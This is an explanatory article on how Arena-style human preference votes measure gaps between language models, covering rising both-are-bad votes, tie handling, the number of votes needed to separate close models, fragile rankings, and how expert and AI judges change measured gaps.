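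| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

People rejected both answers more and more often, but those who chose one favoured the stronger model as much as before. The rise also appears without a regression: in all fourteen model pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share of both-are-bad votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

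The evidence that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed stable is good only for 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes on these pairs. The data begin in May 2023, and in the months that followed, the share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, although there were few votes and few models then. For 2024, the 95% interval allows a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction. Around that year's average of 66.5%, a 1.9-point change is about 15 Elo points on the decisive-vote scale, so a modest change in the underlying gap could have gone unnoticed.

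The share of ties may not have stayed as flat as it seems either. If the new both-are-bad votes had come from ties and decisive votes in proportion to their numbers, the share of ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. The estimated change is −0.09 points a month with a standard error of 0.22, so a fall that large is still possible.

### Voters, prompts and the website

The same voters became harsher over time. The log identifies voters by a code based on their network address, and 24,508 of these codes appeared over at least a month. Among them, both-are-bad votes on a given pair rose by 1.90 points a month. Some voters judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and their 11,642 votes gave an estimate of 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68. A code can represent a household or an office, so this evidence about individuals is imperfect.

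Newcomers also became harsher over time. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they arrived. They may have become used to better AI elsewhere. Having just seen a strong model on Arena made no clear difference to how often voters rejected both answers, so the change does not seem to be a brief reaction to the previous battle.

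Harder prompts could have produced the same trend. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, conversation length and prompt labels, which a single language model had assigned by the same criteria across the whole log. This lowered the estimate only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was still 1.30. The log contained no text, so they could not follow votes on identical prompts. For prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated, the estimate was 1.61, but its standard error of 0.96 makes it inconclusive.

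The researchers also calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to influence the trend to explain all of it. Their influence would have to be 36 times that of the recorded features if all prompt features together explain only slightly more of the variation in votes than the recorded ones do, or 2.7 times if they explain five times as much. Prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, but they may explain more of it than the first figure suggests.

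A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by giving it new background instructions. That would often change the length of its answers. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, both-are-bad votes still rose by 1.16 points a month.

The voting page changed 56 times during the study, and eleven of those changes were large. Rejections rose by 2.61 points a month when the trend is measured between the large changes, but by only 1.03 when it is measured between all 56. The jumps at the large changes were no bigger on average than jumps at dates with no notable change. Rejections therefore appear to have become more common, but the rate of increase is considerably uncertain.

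Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the change in how people voted. Voters may have raised their standard for an answer, or they may have started to read more closely and notice more flaws. Either would produce more both-are-bad votes, and the two explanations can't be told apart using the log.

### Correcting the trend with unchanged models

If voters become stricter towards all models at once, researchers can use votes on some models to correct the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they estimated monthly changes in both-are-bad votes using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

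Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points, with three models still showing a significant upward trend in rejections and one showing a downward trend. Most of the change was therefore common to all the models. Stricter voters would have this effect, but harder prompts could also affect many models at once.

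The correction works only while some old models remain in the battles. Even then, those models receive new prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because the task would also stay the same.

The trend may not have continued at the same rate. The votes end in August 2024 and come from people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. Most pairs were also in use only briefly. For the few that people judged over at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

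Newer votes could provide a partial check. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with full text and separate labels for ties and both-are-bad votes. But the site had changed by then. A new interface let people continue a conversation and vote again with new models, and about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Hard prompts and coding had also become more common, although part of that increase may come from the new model LMArena used to label prompts.

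### The effect on a rating gap

Arena counts both-are-bad votes as ties, so stricter voters can shrink a rating gap even if they still prefer the same model. In a hypothetical calculation, not taken from the study, the stronger of two unchanged models always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes, the average for 2024. "Tie" votes stay at 19% of all votes, while both-are-bad votes rise from 11% to 25%, about the increase that seven months of the 2024 trend would produce.

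| Treatment of votes that name no winner | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Count both kinds as half-wins | 82 | 65 |
| Count ties as half-wins, leave out both-are-bad votes | 92 | 87 |
| Leave out both kinds | 119 | 119 |

The tie share rises from 30% to 44%, and the half-win gap shrinks by a fifth. Leaving out both-are-bad votes would prevent most of this shrinkage. The change would be slower on the real leaderboard because Arena fits old and new votes together.

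To compare scores over time, LMArena gave an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same 1,114 points in every period. This fixes one point on the scale but not the size of its units, so the gaps between models can still shrink. In the example, a model 82 points above Mixtral would fall from 1,196 to 1,179, and one 82 points below it would rise from 1,032 to 1,049, even though none of the models had changed.

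Stricter voting is still a poor explanation for how close the leading models have become. For ties alone to shrink a gap from 97 points to 22, the tie share would have to rise from about a third to 85%, and nothing like that happened during the study. Both-are-bad votes made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Their share barely changed because stricter voting roughly offset the improvement in the models, which was large enough that a typical model from the end of the period would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start.

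Frick and colleagues proposed a way to use both-are-bad votes as information about quality instead of treating them as ties. Their "grounded" version of the Rao-Kupper model adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1. If the two real models have strengths α and β, then

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + α + β)

Two strong models are therefore less likely to receive a both-are-bad vote than two weak ones, even if the gap within each pair is the same. The ratings then reflect a model's absolute quality as well as how it compares with others.

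But an absolute rating depends on the voters' standards. For the fourteen pairs that Chen and colleagues followed from 2023 into 2024, a rise in both-are-bad votes from 15.5% to 23.3% means α + β fell by 40%. If the gap between the two models stayed the same, each would seem to have lost about 88 Elo points, even though neither had changed. Anyone comparing such ratings across years would need to make the same kind of correction, using models that had not changed.

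### Asking two separate questions

Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters to choose the better answer every time, and asking separately whether the answers are acceptable. At present, someone who finds both answers bad but one clearly less so must either vote for the better answer or reject both. With two questions, they could record both opinions.

This would also keep the rating gap the same if only voters' standards changed. Stricter voters might call more answers unacceptable, but their forced choices of the better answer, from which the gap is calculated, would not change. Voters who read more closely, however, may notice more errors and also change which answer they prefer.

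Peirce and Jastrow similarly made each other choose a weight and then rate their confidence. But confidence is different from acceptability, since a voter can be certain that both answers are terrible. Asking whether the answers are acceptable would therefore not show whether the voter had guessed. Detecting guesses would require a third question or some pairs of identical answers.

Forced choice also has drawbacks. Position and length can sway voters who see no difference, and the extra question takes time, so volunteers may cast fewer votes. One compromise would be to ask both questions in a random sample of battles and use the results to estimate which way voters lean when they choose "tie" or "both are bad".

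Voters would probably still become stricter over time about what counts as acceptable. Chen and colleagues do not think platforms should remove all of that change, because people may need more from AI than they did a year earlier. They recommend reporting one figure based on a fixed standard and another based on the current standard.

A proposed experiment would test why standards rise. Some people would first use a stronger AI model and others a weaker one. Everyone would then judge the same saved answers, choosing the better of each pair and saying whether each answer was acceptable. Including answers with known flaws would show whether people who had used the stronger model noticed more errors or had become less willing to accept the errors they saw.

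## How many votes it takes to separate two close models

A rating gap can shrink without becoming harder to detect, because detection depends on the gap's size relative to its random error, and the half-win rule reduces both. The number of votes needed to show which of two models is better therefore depends on how many votes are decisive and how lopsided those votes are.

The independent researcher Wilson Y. Lee gives a formula for this number in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, from January 2026. In it, δ stands for the stronger model's decisive win share minus one half, so a 55% share is a δ of 0.05. (This is not the δ of the taste tests.) With n decisive votes, the observed win share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The usual test at the 5% level declares a winner if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens by luck in 5% of comparisons between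 equal models. To pass the test nine times in ten, known as 90% power, the true share must be another 1.28 standard errors away, or 3.24 in total. Setting δ equal to 3.24/(2√n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A model that wins 60% of decisive votes needs 263 of them to establish its lead. One that wins 55% needs about 1,050, and one that wins 51% needs 26,300.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full comparison needs about 731 votes. But a pilot of that size has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The comparison would need only 66 votes if the true share were 70%, and no number would be enough if it were 50%. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

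### How common close pairs are

Lee found 34 pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate, with a median δ of 0.32, which takes about 26 votes. Six pairs, or 18%, had a δ of at most 0.10, and the median for those six was about 506 votes. With so few pairs, the figures for close ones are imprecise. An estimated one pair in ten has a δ below 0.082, but the 95% interval for that threshold runs from 0.057 to 0.186, or from 809 votes down to 76.

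Near-ties seemed more common for code. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs before they vote, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had a δ of at most 0.10. Lee concludes that code is hard to judge even when voters can see whether it works. However, this analysis included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. A model with a 70% chance of winning each decisive vote will end up with between 40% and 60% of ten votes about a third of the time, so many of the 27 pairs may not be close.

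Lee also compared Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee says this is why a curated set of questions separates models more easily. But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair, so its win rate was either 0 or 1, whereas MT-Bench had several votes per question. An average of several votes varies less than a single vote, even if the questions are no better. Near-ties were about as common on MT-Bench (3 of 15 pairs) as on Arena, though not all in the same pairs.

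Most pairs of models at the top of today's leaderboard are close. In November, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. With 36% ties, that gap amounts to a δ of about 0.076, so any two of the top fifteen models would count as a near-tie by Lee's standard.

### The same test with and without ties

Under the half-win rule, a tie lies exactly at the even split, so it adds nothing to the scatter around it. For a close pair, the variance of a single score is therefore (1 − T)/4 and not the ¼ that applies to wins and losses alone. With N votes in total, the standard error of the average score is

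½ × √((1 − T)/N)

The stronger model's lead over an even split is (1 − T) × δ. Dividing this lead by its standard error gives

2δ × √((1 − T) × N)

Since (1 − T) × N is the number of decisive votes, n, this equals 2δ√n, the same value that a test on the decisive votes alone would give. The half-win rule shrinks the gap but makes the measurement proportionally more precise.

For a 25-point gap under the half-win rule, the expected score is 53.6%, a lead of 0.0359. If the tie share is 36%, dividing by 0.64 gives a δ of 0.056. The formula then asks for about 835 decisive votes, and collecting them takes about 1,300 votes in total. Smaller gaps take many more:

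| Gap under the half-win rule | Decisive win share | Decisive votes needed | Total votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 55.6% | 835 | 1,300 |
| 10 points | 52.2% | 5,200 | 8,100 |
| 7 points | 51.6% | 10,600 | 16,600 |
| 5 points | 51.1% | 20,800 | 32,500 |

Using the wrong variance makes ties look more harmful than they are. Putting the 25-point lead of 0.0359 directly into Lee's formula would give 2,040 votes, 56% too many. This mistake seems to appear in an appendix to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* When Lee counted ties as half-wins, the cutoff margin for the closest tenth of pairs fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and the estimated number of votes rose from 186 to 300, which is the increase the formula for wins and losses would produce. The drop in the margin suggests that about 21% of votes were ties. The correct total would then be about 236 votes, of which 186 are decisive.

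The same appendix also reports results under a harsher rule, which counts every tie as a loss for whichever model comes first in the data. This rule favors the second model. If two equal models tied in 20% of votes, the second would appear to win 60% of the time.

Arena's main leaderboard counts ties, and Arena also lists ratings that leave them out, so the effect is visible in practice. These are four of the leading models in late 2026, with 95% intervals:

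| Rank | Rating with ties | Votes | Rating without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1,550 ± 13 | 3,309 |
| 2 | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1,547 ± 7 | 15,792 |
| 4 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 1,526 ± 8 | 11,852 |
| 8 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 1,519 ± 5 | 49,021 |

Leaving out ties widened the second model's lead over the eighth from 21 points to 28, but it also widened the intervals around the ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the lead is 3.3 times its margin of error with or without ties. Rank spreads hardly changed either; the fifth model's went from 3–10 to 3–11.

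The vote counts fell by about 24%, so the leading models now seem to tie less often than the models in the 2023–24 data did. Detecting a 25-point gap would take about 1,550 votes with a tie share of 24%, which is more than with a share of 36%. When fewer votes are ties, the same gap (counting each tie as half a win) comes from decisive votes that are less lopsided.

Removing the tie button would make every vote decisive, but it would not necessarily help, because some of the new votes would be close to guesses. Suppose again that a pair has 36% ties and a half-win gap of 25 points. The comparison needs 1,300 votes when voters can call a tie. If tied voters had to choose and split evenly, it would need 2,040. If they leaned about a quarter as strongly as other voters, as the Rao-Kupper model predicts, the reported gap would be larger, but the comparison would still need about 1,540 votes.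 Tied voters can therefore guess better than chance, as Jastrow did with his weights, and still make the comparison less efficient. Forced choice would save votes only if they leaned at least 44% as strongly as other voters.

### Votes from other matchups

Few pairs of models on Arena could have 1,300 head-to-head votes. If all the votes on Arena's November leaderboard were spread evenly over every possible pair, each pair would have about 100. The ratings can still separate many models because each model's rating draws on its votes against every opponent.

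If two models are never compared directly, they can still be compared through many evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known precisely. Each model's rating then has its own random error, so the variance of the difference doubles. With a 36% tie share, each model would need about 2,600 votes to establish a 25-point gap and about 65,000 to establish a 5-point gap. The total is four times what a direct comparison would need, but the votes also help to rate the opponents. The calculation assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds, but direct votes between related models have been more lopsided than their ratings predicted.

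A site can also choose which votes to collect. In 2024, LMSYS described a rule that picks each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If votes vary equally for both pairs, the rule would pick a pair with 100 votes about 32 times as often as a pair with 1,000.

Lee proves a limit on how much choosing prompts well can reduce the number of votes needed. If the difference between two models is spread over many types of prompt, no way of dividing the votes among those types does substantially better than following their natural proportions. The proof considers the worst case, in which the models differ most on the types of prompt the researcher tests least.

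*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate rankings from about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. For each pair, the procedure keeps two running scores that start at 1, one for the evidence that model A is better and one for model B. Each vote multiplies the scores up or down, and the comparison stops when either reaches 20. The score for the worse model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researchers can check after every vote without raising the error rate. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the procedure uses those more often, with weights to correct for the selection. A sorting algorithm decides which pairs to compare.

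These savings do not contradict Lee's theorem, which allows for constant factors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive how fast the evidence grows when the predictions are perfect. Their formula implies that choosing prompts can at best halve the number of votes, so most of the saving must come from stopping early and skipping unnecessary pairs. A close pair still needs four times as many votes when δ halves. The method assumes that judges always name a winner and that the evaluator picks the prompts, while Arena's users write their own.

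### Errors that votes share

All these counts assume that votes are independent. If votes share an error, collecting more of them does not average it out. With a correlation of ρ between any two votes, the variance of the average of n votes is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one vote. As n grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. The votes can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, so a correlation of 0.001 caps the effective sample at 1,000.

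Lee calculated that a comparison with a δ of 0.05, which needs 1,051 independent votes, needs 1,174 if the correlation between votes is 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough. Correlation matters much less when the difference between models is large. For the median Arena pair, even a correlation of 0.01 only raises the requirement from 26 votes to 34.

A correlation of 0.001 between votes would result if something shifted the win share in all the votes together by a typical 1.6 percentage points. A display fault that cuts off one model's longer answers could cause such a shift, and so could an unusual run of prompts. With a correlation even this small and a 36% tie share, the smallest half-win gap a test could detect with 90% power is about 23 points, two thirds of the range covered by November's top fifteen. Detecting a 5-point gap would require a correlation below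 0.00005.

It is unclear whether Arena's votes share such an error. Lee allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found practically no effect, but over 99.9% of prompts had only one vote for a given pair, so there was almost no such correlation to measure. The check did not cover correlation between votes by the same person or from the same week. Correlation within each person's votes would be less serious, because different people's errors would still average out. If everyone cast ten votes with a correlation of 0.1 between them, a comparison would need 1.9 times as many votes as it would if the votes were independent, but votes from more people would keep reducing the error.

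Entering one model twice provides a partial check. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. The experiment was too small to reveal a shared error of 10 points, and a bias that affected both copies equally would have cancelled out anyway. With this margin of error, a company that entered two identical copies and kept only the higher score would inflate its rating by about 6 points on average.

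### Two votes that decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a way to find the votes that matter most to a ranking. The researchers estimated how much dropping each vote would change the difference between two ratings, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. Because of this refitting, any change the method reports is real, though it can miss some fragile rankings.

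In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, dropping two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-place model had lost to a far weaker one. When GPT-5.1 was used to compare the answers, it picked the losing answer both times as the one a typical user would prefer. An upset affects a rating more than an expected result does, but for a model with thousands of votes the effect is still only a fraction of a point, so the lead must have been tiny.

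Random deletions changed the rankings much less. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. First place never changed in the other eight data sets they studied. Using confidence intervals instead of raw ranks made the result somewhat more stable, but dropping 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. Rankings that don't rely on human judgement can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two NBA teams.

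More votes reduce random error, but they do not fix this problem. Suppose one model wins 51% of a million decisive votes against another. Its lead is 20 standard errors, too large to be luck, yet dropping 20,000 of its wins, 2% of the votes, would erase it. With 10,000 votes, the lead would be only 2 standard errors, but erasing it would still require dropping 2% of the votes. In a direct comparison, that share is 2δ for any number of votes. A large sample can therefore make a small lead statistically certain while leaving it dependent on a small share of the votes, which matters if some voters are bots or choose at random.

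### When a test finds no difference

A comparison with too few votes will usually miss a real difference between two models. If the true gap is 5 points, the tie share is 36% and a pair has 500 votes, the test has only about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference. Lee therefore warns that inconclusive evaluations "are not evidence of model equivalence".

Significant results from such a small comparison are also unreliable. With 500 votes, the estimated gap must exceed about 24 points to be significant, so every significant estimate would be almost five times the true 5-point gap or larger. About one in eight of these results would put the wrong model ahead. Reporting only the significant comparisons would therefore exaggerate the gaps between models, whereas the half-win rule shrinks them.

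A confidence interval is more informative than a test result alone. If the 320 decisive votes among those 500 split 163 to 157, the half-win gap is about 4 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to 29. These votes are compatible with equal models, but also with a lead of 25 points. Lee would call the comparison underpowered, which is right if a lead of that size matters, but this does not mean that the models really differ.

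Showing that two models are practically equal takes an equivalence test, as in taste research. The usual version checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside a limit chosen in advance. Two models that really are equal need about 2.71/δ² decisive votes for a 90% chance of passing, where δ is now the limit expressed as a win share minus one half. Detecting a gap of that size takes almost the same number. With 36% ties, it takes about 1,340 votes to show that two models are within 25 points of each other, and about 33,400 to show that they are within 5.

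An error that voters share can make an equivalence test wrong too. If voters' liking for one model's formatting offsets the other's better reasoning, a large sample will give a narrow confidence interval around zero for the gap between the models. Voters would have no overall preference, but one model's answers could still be better.

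## How the measured gap changes with the judge

Collecting more votes cannot remove an error that all the voters share. When a crowd rates two models as nearly tied, a better test is to change the judges or to show the same judges something they had not seen. Researchers have tried both, and the measured gap has often changed a great deal, though not always because the new judges were better.

### Single sentences and whole articles

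In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated news as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored translations one sentence at a time, and the best versions of the system did not score significantly differently from the human translators. The researchers defined parity as the lack of a significant difference, which is easier for a system to achieve when the test is less sensitive.

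Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators a Microsoft machine translation beside a human one and asked which was better, allowing ties. Some translators judged adequacy, meaning how well the English conveyed the Chinese original. Others saw only the English and judged its fluency. Both groups compared single sentences and whole articles.

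| Judgement | Human better | Tie | Machine better | Human share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% | 46% |
| Adequacy, articles | 52% | 11% | 37% | 58% |
| Fluency, sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% | 62% |
| Fluency, articles | 50% | 29% | 22% | 69% |

When judging adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. Their expertise alone was not enough to reveal the difference. A translated sentence can read well by itself but use a different name for a person or product than the previous sentence did, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

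Läubli, Sennrich and Volk left ties out of their significance tests, and found that counting them as half-wins would not have changed which results were significant. Counting them does shrink the measured gap, however. When translators judged fluency on whole articles instead of sentences, their preference for the human translations grew from 82 to 141 Elo points among decisive votes, but only from 68 to 98 with ties counted as half-wins, because they also called more ties.

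Translation researchers have since moved towards asking judges to mark specific errors in context. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to find and classify errors with the whole document in view. They studied leading systems from the 2020 edition of WMT, the field's main annual comparison. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from WMT's crowd workers and clearly preferred the human translations. In 2024 WMT adopted a cheaper method called error span annotation, in which judges highlight errors, mark each as minor or major, and then give an overall score. Another reader can check a highlighted error much more easily than a bare preference.

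### Experts on business decisions

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business specialists to test six recent chatbots. The specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two specialists marked every answer without knowing which chatbot had written it, and ranked the six answers to each question. The marking took more than 4,000 hours.

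| Model | Checklist items met | Questions solved | Ranked first | Average rank | Elo points behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9% | 56.9% | 49.5% | 2.13 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.3% | 22.5% | 2.85 | 105 |
| Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 3.24 | 156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 26.9% | 7.9% | 3.73 | 220 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 21.1% | 5.0% | 4.18 | 279 |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 18.4% | 5.7% | 4.87 | 380 |

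The figures in the last column are calculated from the paper's average ranks and do not appear in the paper. An average rank of 2.13 among six means that Fable 5's answer beat 77% of its rivals on average, and the Bradley-Terry model can convert such shares into rating gaps.

The size of a gap depends heavily on the measure, even with the same judges and the same answers. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 7 percentage points on the checklist but by 17 on questions solved. An answer counts as solved if it meets 60% of its checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 on separate quality ratings. Both models' checklist averages are close to 60%, so a modest difference in quality moves many answers across that threshold.

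Crowd ratings for these models are only partly comparable. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), which summarised Arena's data from July 23, 2026, described the differences between first and tenth place as often too small to be statistically significant. Fable 5's Arena rating was 1,506 around September and 1,504 on the November leaderboard. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.8 was in November's top fifteen, so if Arena still rated them, they trailed Fable 5 by at least 11 points. The gap could be much larger, so the comparison does not show that Arena's voters missed any difference between the models.

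Even complete ratings would not put the two results on one scale, because a percentage of checklist items has no fixed value in Elo points and the converted gaps are in units of the specialists' own judgement noise. The questions also differ. EuroExec's question writers had to rewrite each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. Arena's voters send many everyday requests that most models handle well. No crowd judged the EuroExec answers, so the wide gaps could come from the questions as much as from the judges.

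Two specialists put a given pair of answers in the same order only about two times in three. The ten strictest judges did not clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5, although Arnal and colleagues think this may be noise in a small sample. The full panel separated the models reliably because it averaged over many questions. About 100 questions would typically have been enough to establish the order.

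The people who wrote the checklists also answered 33 of the questions themselves. Their answers solved 92.4% of these questions, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5, but having written the checklists gave them a large advantage on that measure. Other specialists, who did not know which answer was human, ranked the human answer first 74% of the time. This ranking is better evidence that the models still fell short of experts on these tasks.

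### Arena's expert prompts

Arena's separate ranking on expert prompts comes closer to comparing the same models under two conditions. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 1, 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on the general leaderboard (1,465 to 1,460), giving it an expected score of 50.7%. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 led by 105 points (1,545 to 1,440), giving it an expected score of 64.7%.

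The expert and general votes must reward different things, because the order of the models reversed. Fewer ties could not plausibly explain the change. If a third of general votes are ties, removing their effect would widen a small gap by about half, not turn 5 points into 105. If expert voters had the same preferences as everyone else but judged with less noise, every existing lead would grow, including Grok's small one.

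LMArena attributes the change to experts' higher standards, but it selects expert prompts, not expert voters. It says it identifies these prompts by their depth of reasoning and specificity. People who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than the average user, but their requests are also harder, which may widen the gap between models no matter who votes. LMArena could distinguish between these explanations by having ordinary users vote on answers to expert prompts.

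The pair is also an extreme example, because Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts, the most of any of the 139 models LMArena compared. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason at length before answering and a loss of 9 for the others. Still, two models that nearly tie on the general leaderboard can differ greatly on a particular kind of work.

### Eight models near the bottom of a scale

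Closer marking does not always widen a gap. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 volunteers compare answers from ten AI systems with reference answers that experts had written. For each of 62 questions, every volunteer rated every system from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (completely faithful). The researchers converted the ratings into a percentage:

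deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%. The other eight systems fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. In equivalence tests, all 28 pairs of those eight were equal to within 5 percentage points, or a fifth of a rating point.

The eight systems in this cluster had the lowest ratings in the study, averaging 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5. Aledhari and colleagues call the cluster a ceiling, but a high deviation is a bad result, so any limit imposed by the scale would be a floor. An answer rated 1 cannot be rated lower, which could hide differences between weak answers.

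The results by subject offer some support for this. In the three subjects where the eight systems did worst (professional knowledge, reasoning and coding), the best and worst systems were 2.7 to 3.3 points apart. In the other three, where scores were slightly further from the floor, the gap was 3.7 to 4.9 points. But the floor did not remove all variation in the scores, because the eight systems' scores rose and fell together from question to question, with correlations of at least 0.85.

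Using a single reference answer is probably a larger problem. GPT-5.2 had a deviation of nearly 80% in mathematics, which would be very surprising if the scale measured correctness. The researchers acknowledge that a correct answer can receive a low rating if it covers different points from the reference. Systems can then look equally bad even when they depart from the reference in different ways or with different effects.

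Arena's voters distinguish between some of the eight systems. In November 2026, Arena ranked Grok 4.1 69th and Llama 4 Maverick 260th. The volunteers rated Llama slightly higher, at 77.6% deviation against Grok's 79.1%. Arena's voters may be rewarding style that has nothing to do with the reference answers, but systems can still be equivalent on one scale and differ on another.

The equivalence result also depends on whether the analysis compared the systems question by question, which is unclear. The paper describes a test that treats each system's 62 question scores as a separate sample. For that test, the published confidence intervals imply a 90% interval of about −1 to 7 points for the 2.9-point difference between Llama and DeepSeek, which extends past the 5-point limit. A question-by-question comparison would give a much narrower interval, and the high correlations suggest that it would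 support equivalence. So the conclusion may be right, but the described test does not seem able to produce it for the most widely separated pairs.

The large gap between the top two systems and the rest also calls for some caution. The volunteers rated the answers with the system names removed, but they had earlier pasted the questions into each named system themselves, so some may have recognised answers they had already seen.

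### AI judges that widen the gap

Replacing human judges with software can widen or narrow a measured gap. In Aledhari and colleagues' study, Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 percentage points apart when the volunteers judged them, but 1.2 points apart on automatic measures of similarity to the reference. Language models used as judges often widen the gap instead.

Arnal and colleagues had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, fill in the same forms as their specialists. It ranked the six models in the same order but spread them further apart. The gap between the best and worst checklist scores grew from 24 percentage points to 34, and the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 grew from 3.5 to 9.9. The AI judge gave Fable 5 nearly the same checklist score as the specialists did, but scored every other model lower than they did.

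The AI judge's rankings also agreed better with individual specialists' rankings (average Kendall's tau of 0.47) than the specialists' rankings agreed with one another (0.34). This may be because the AI's rankings contain less random variation than one person's. Arnal and colleagues instead call the result an artifact of the AI's more variable scores, but that is less likely because stretching the scores would not change Kendall's tau. A judge can be consistent enough to agree fairly well with everyone and still misjudge the size of the gaps between models.

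The measured gap differed much more between human and AI judges in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compared short stories by models trained to reason at length with stories by models that lacked this training. The 60 pairs of stories matched GPT-5 against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair and chose the better story, with no option to call a tie. They chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of 420 votes. An AI judge preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%.

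These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts single votes and the second counts pairs. The AI judge decided each pair by its average score on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and averaging removes noise. If the seven readers had decided each pair by majority, voting independently at the rates observed for each match-up, the reasoning models would have won about 61% of pairs. A 61% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 76 Elo points, while 98.3% corresponds to more than 700.

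The DeepSeek stories count against the possibility that the AI judge was simply more sensitive and detected a real advantage that human readers barely noticed. Readers chose DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9% of votes, with a 95% interval from 27% to 58%, while the AI judge chose it in 19 of 20 pairs and matched the readers' majority in only 30% of those pairs. Less noise would have made the readers' slight preference for DeepSeek-V3 clearer instead of reversing it.

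The researchers had already tested the AI judge on about four fifths of an older set of 97 stories. Its scores correlated at 0.644 with average human ratings, compared with about 0.51 for one earlier AI judge. The 0.644 is somewhat inflated because they had used the same stories to select the judge's components. The older set also included many stories by weaker models, so its stories differed more in quality than those in this study. A judge that can tell good stories from poor ones may still rely on superficial features when both stories are good. In this study, the AI judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, though the two DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length.

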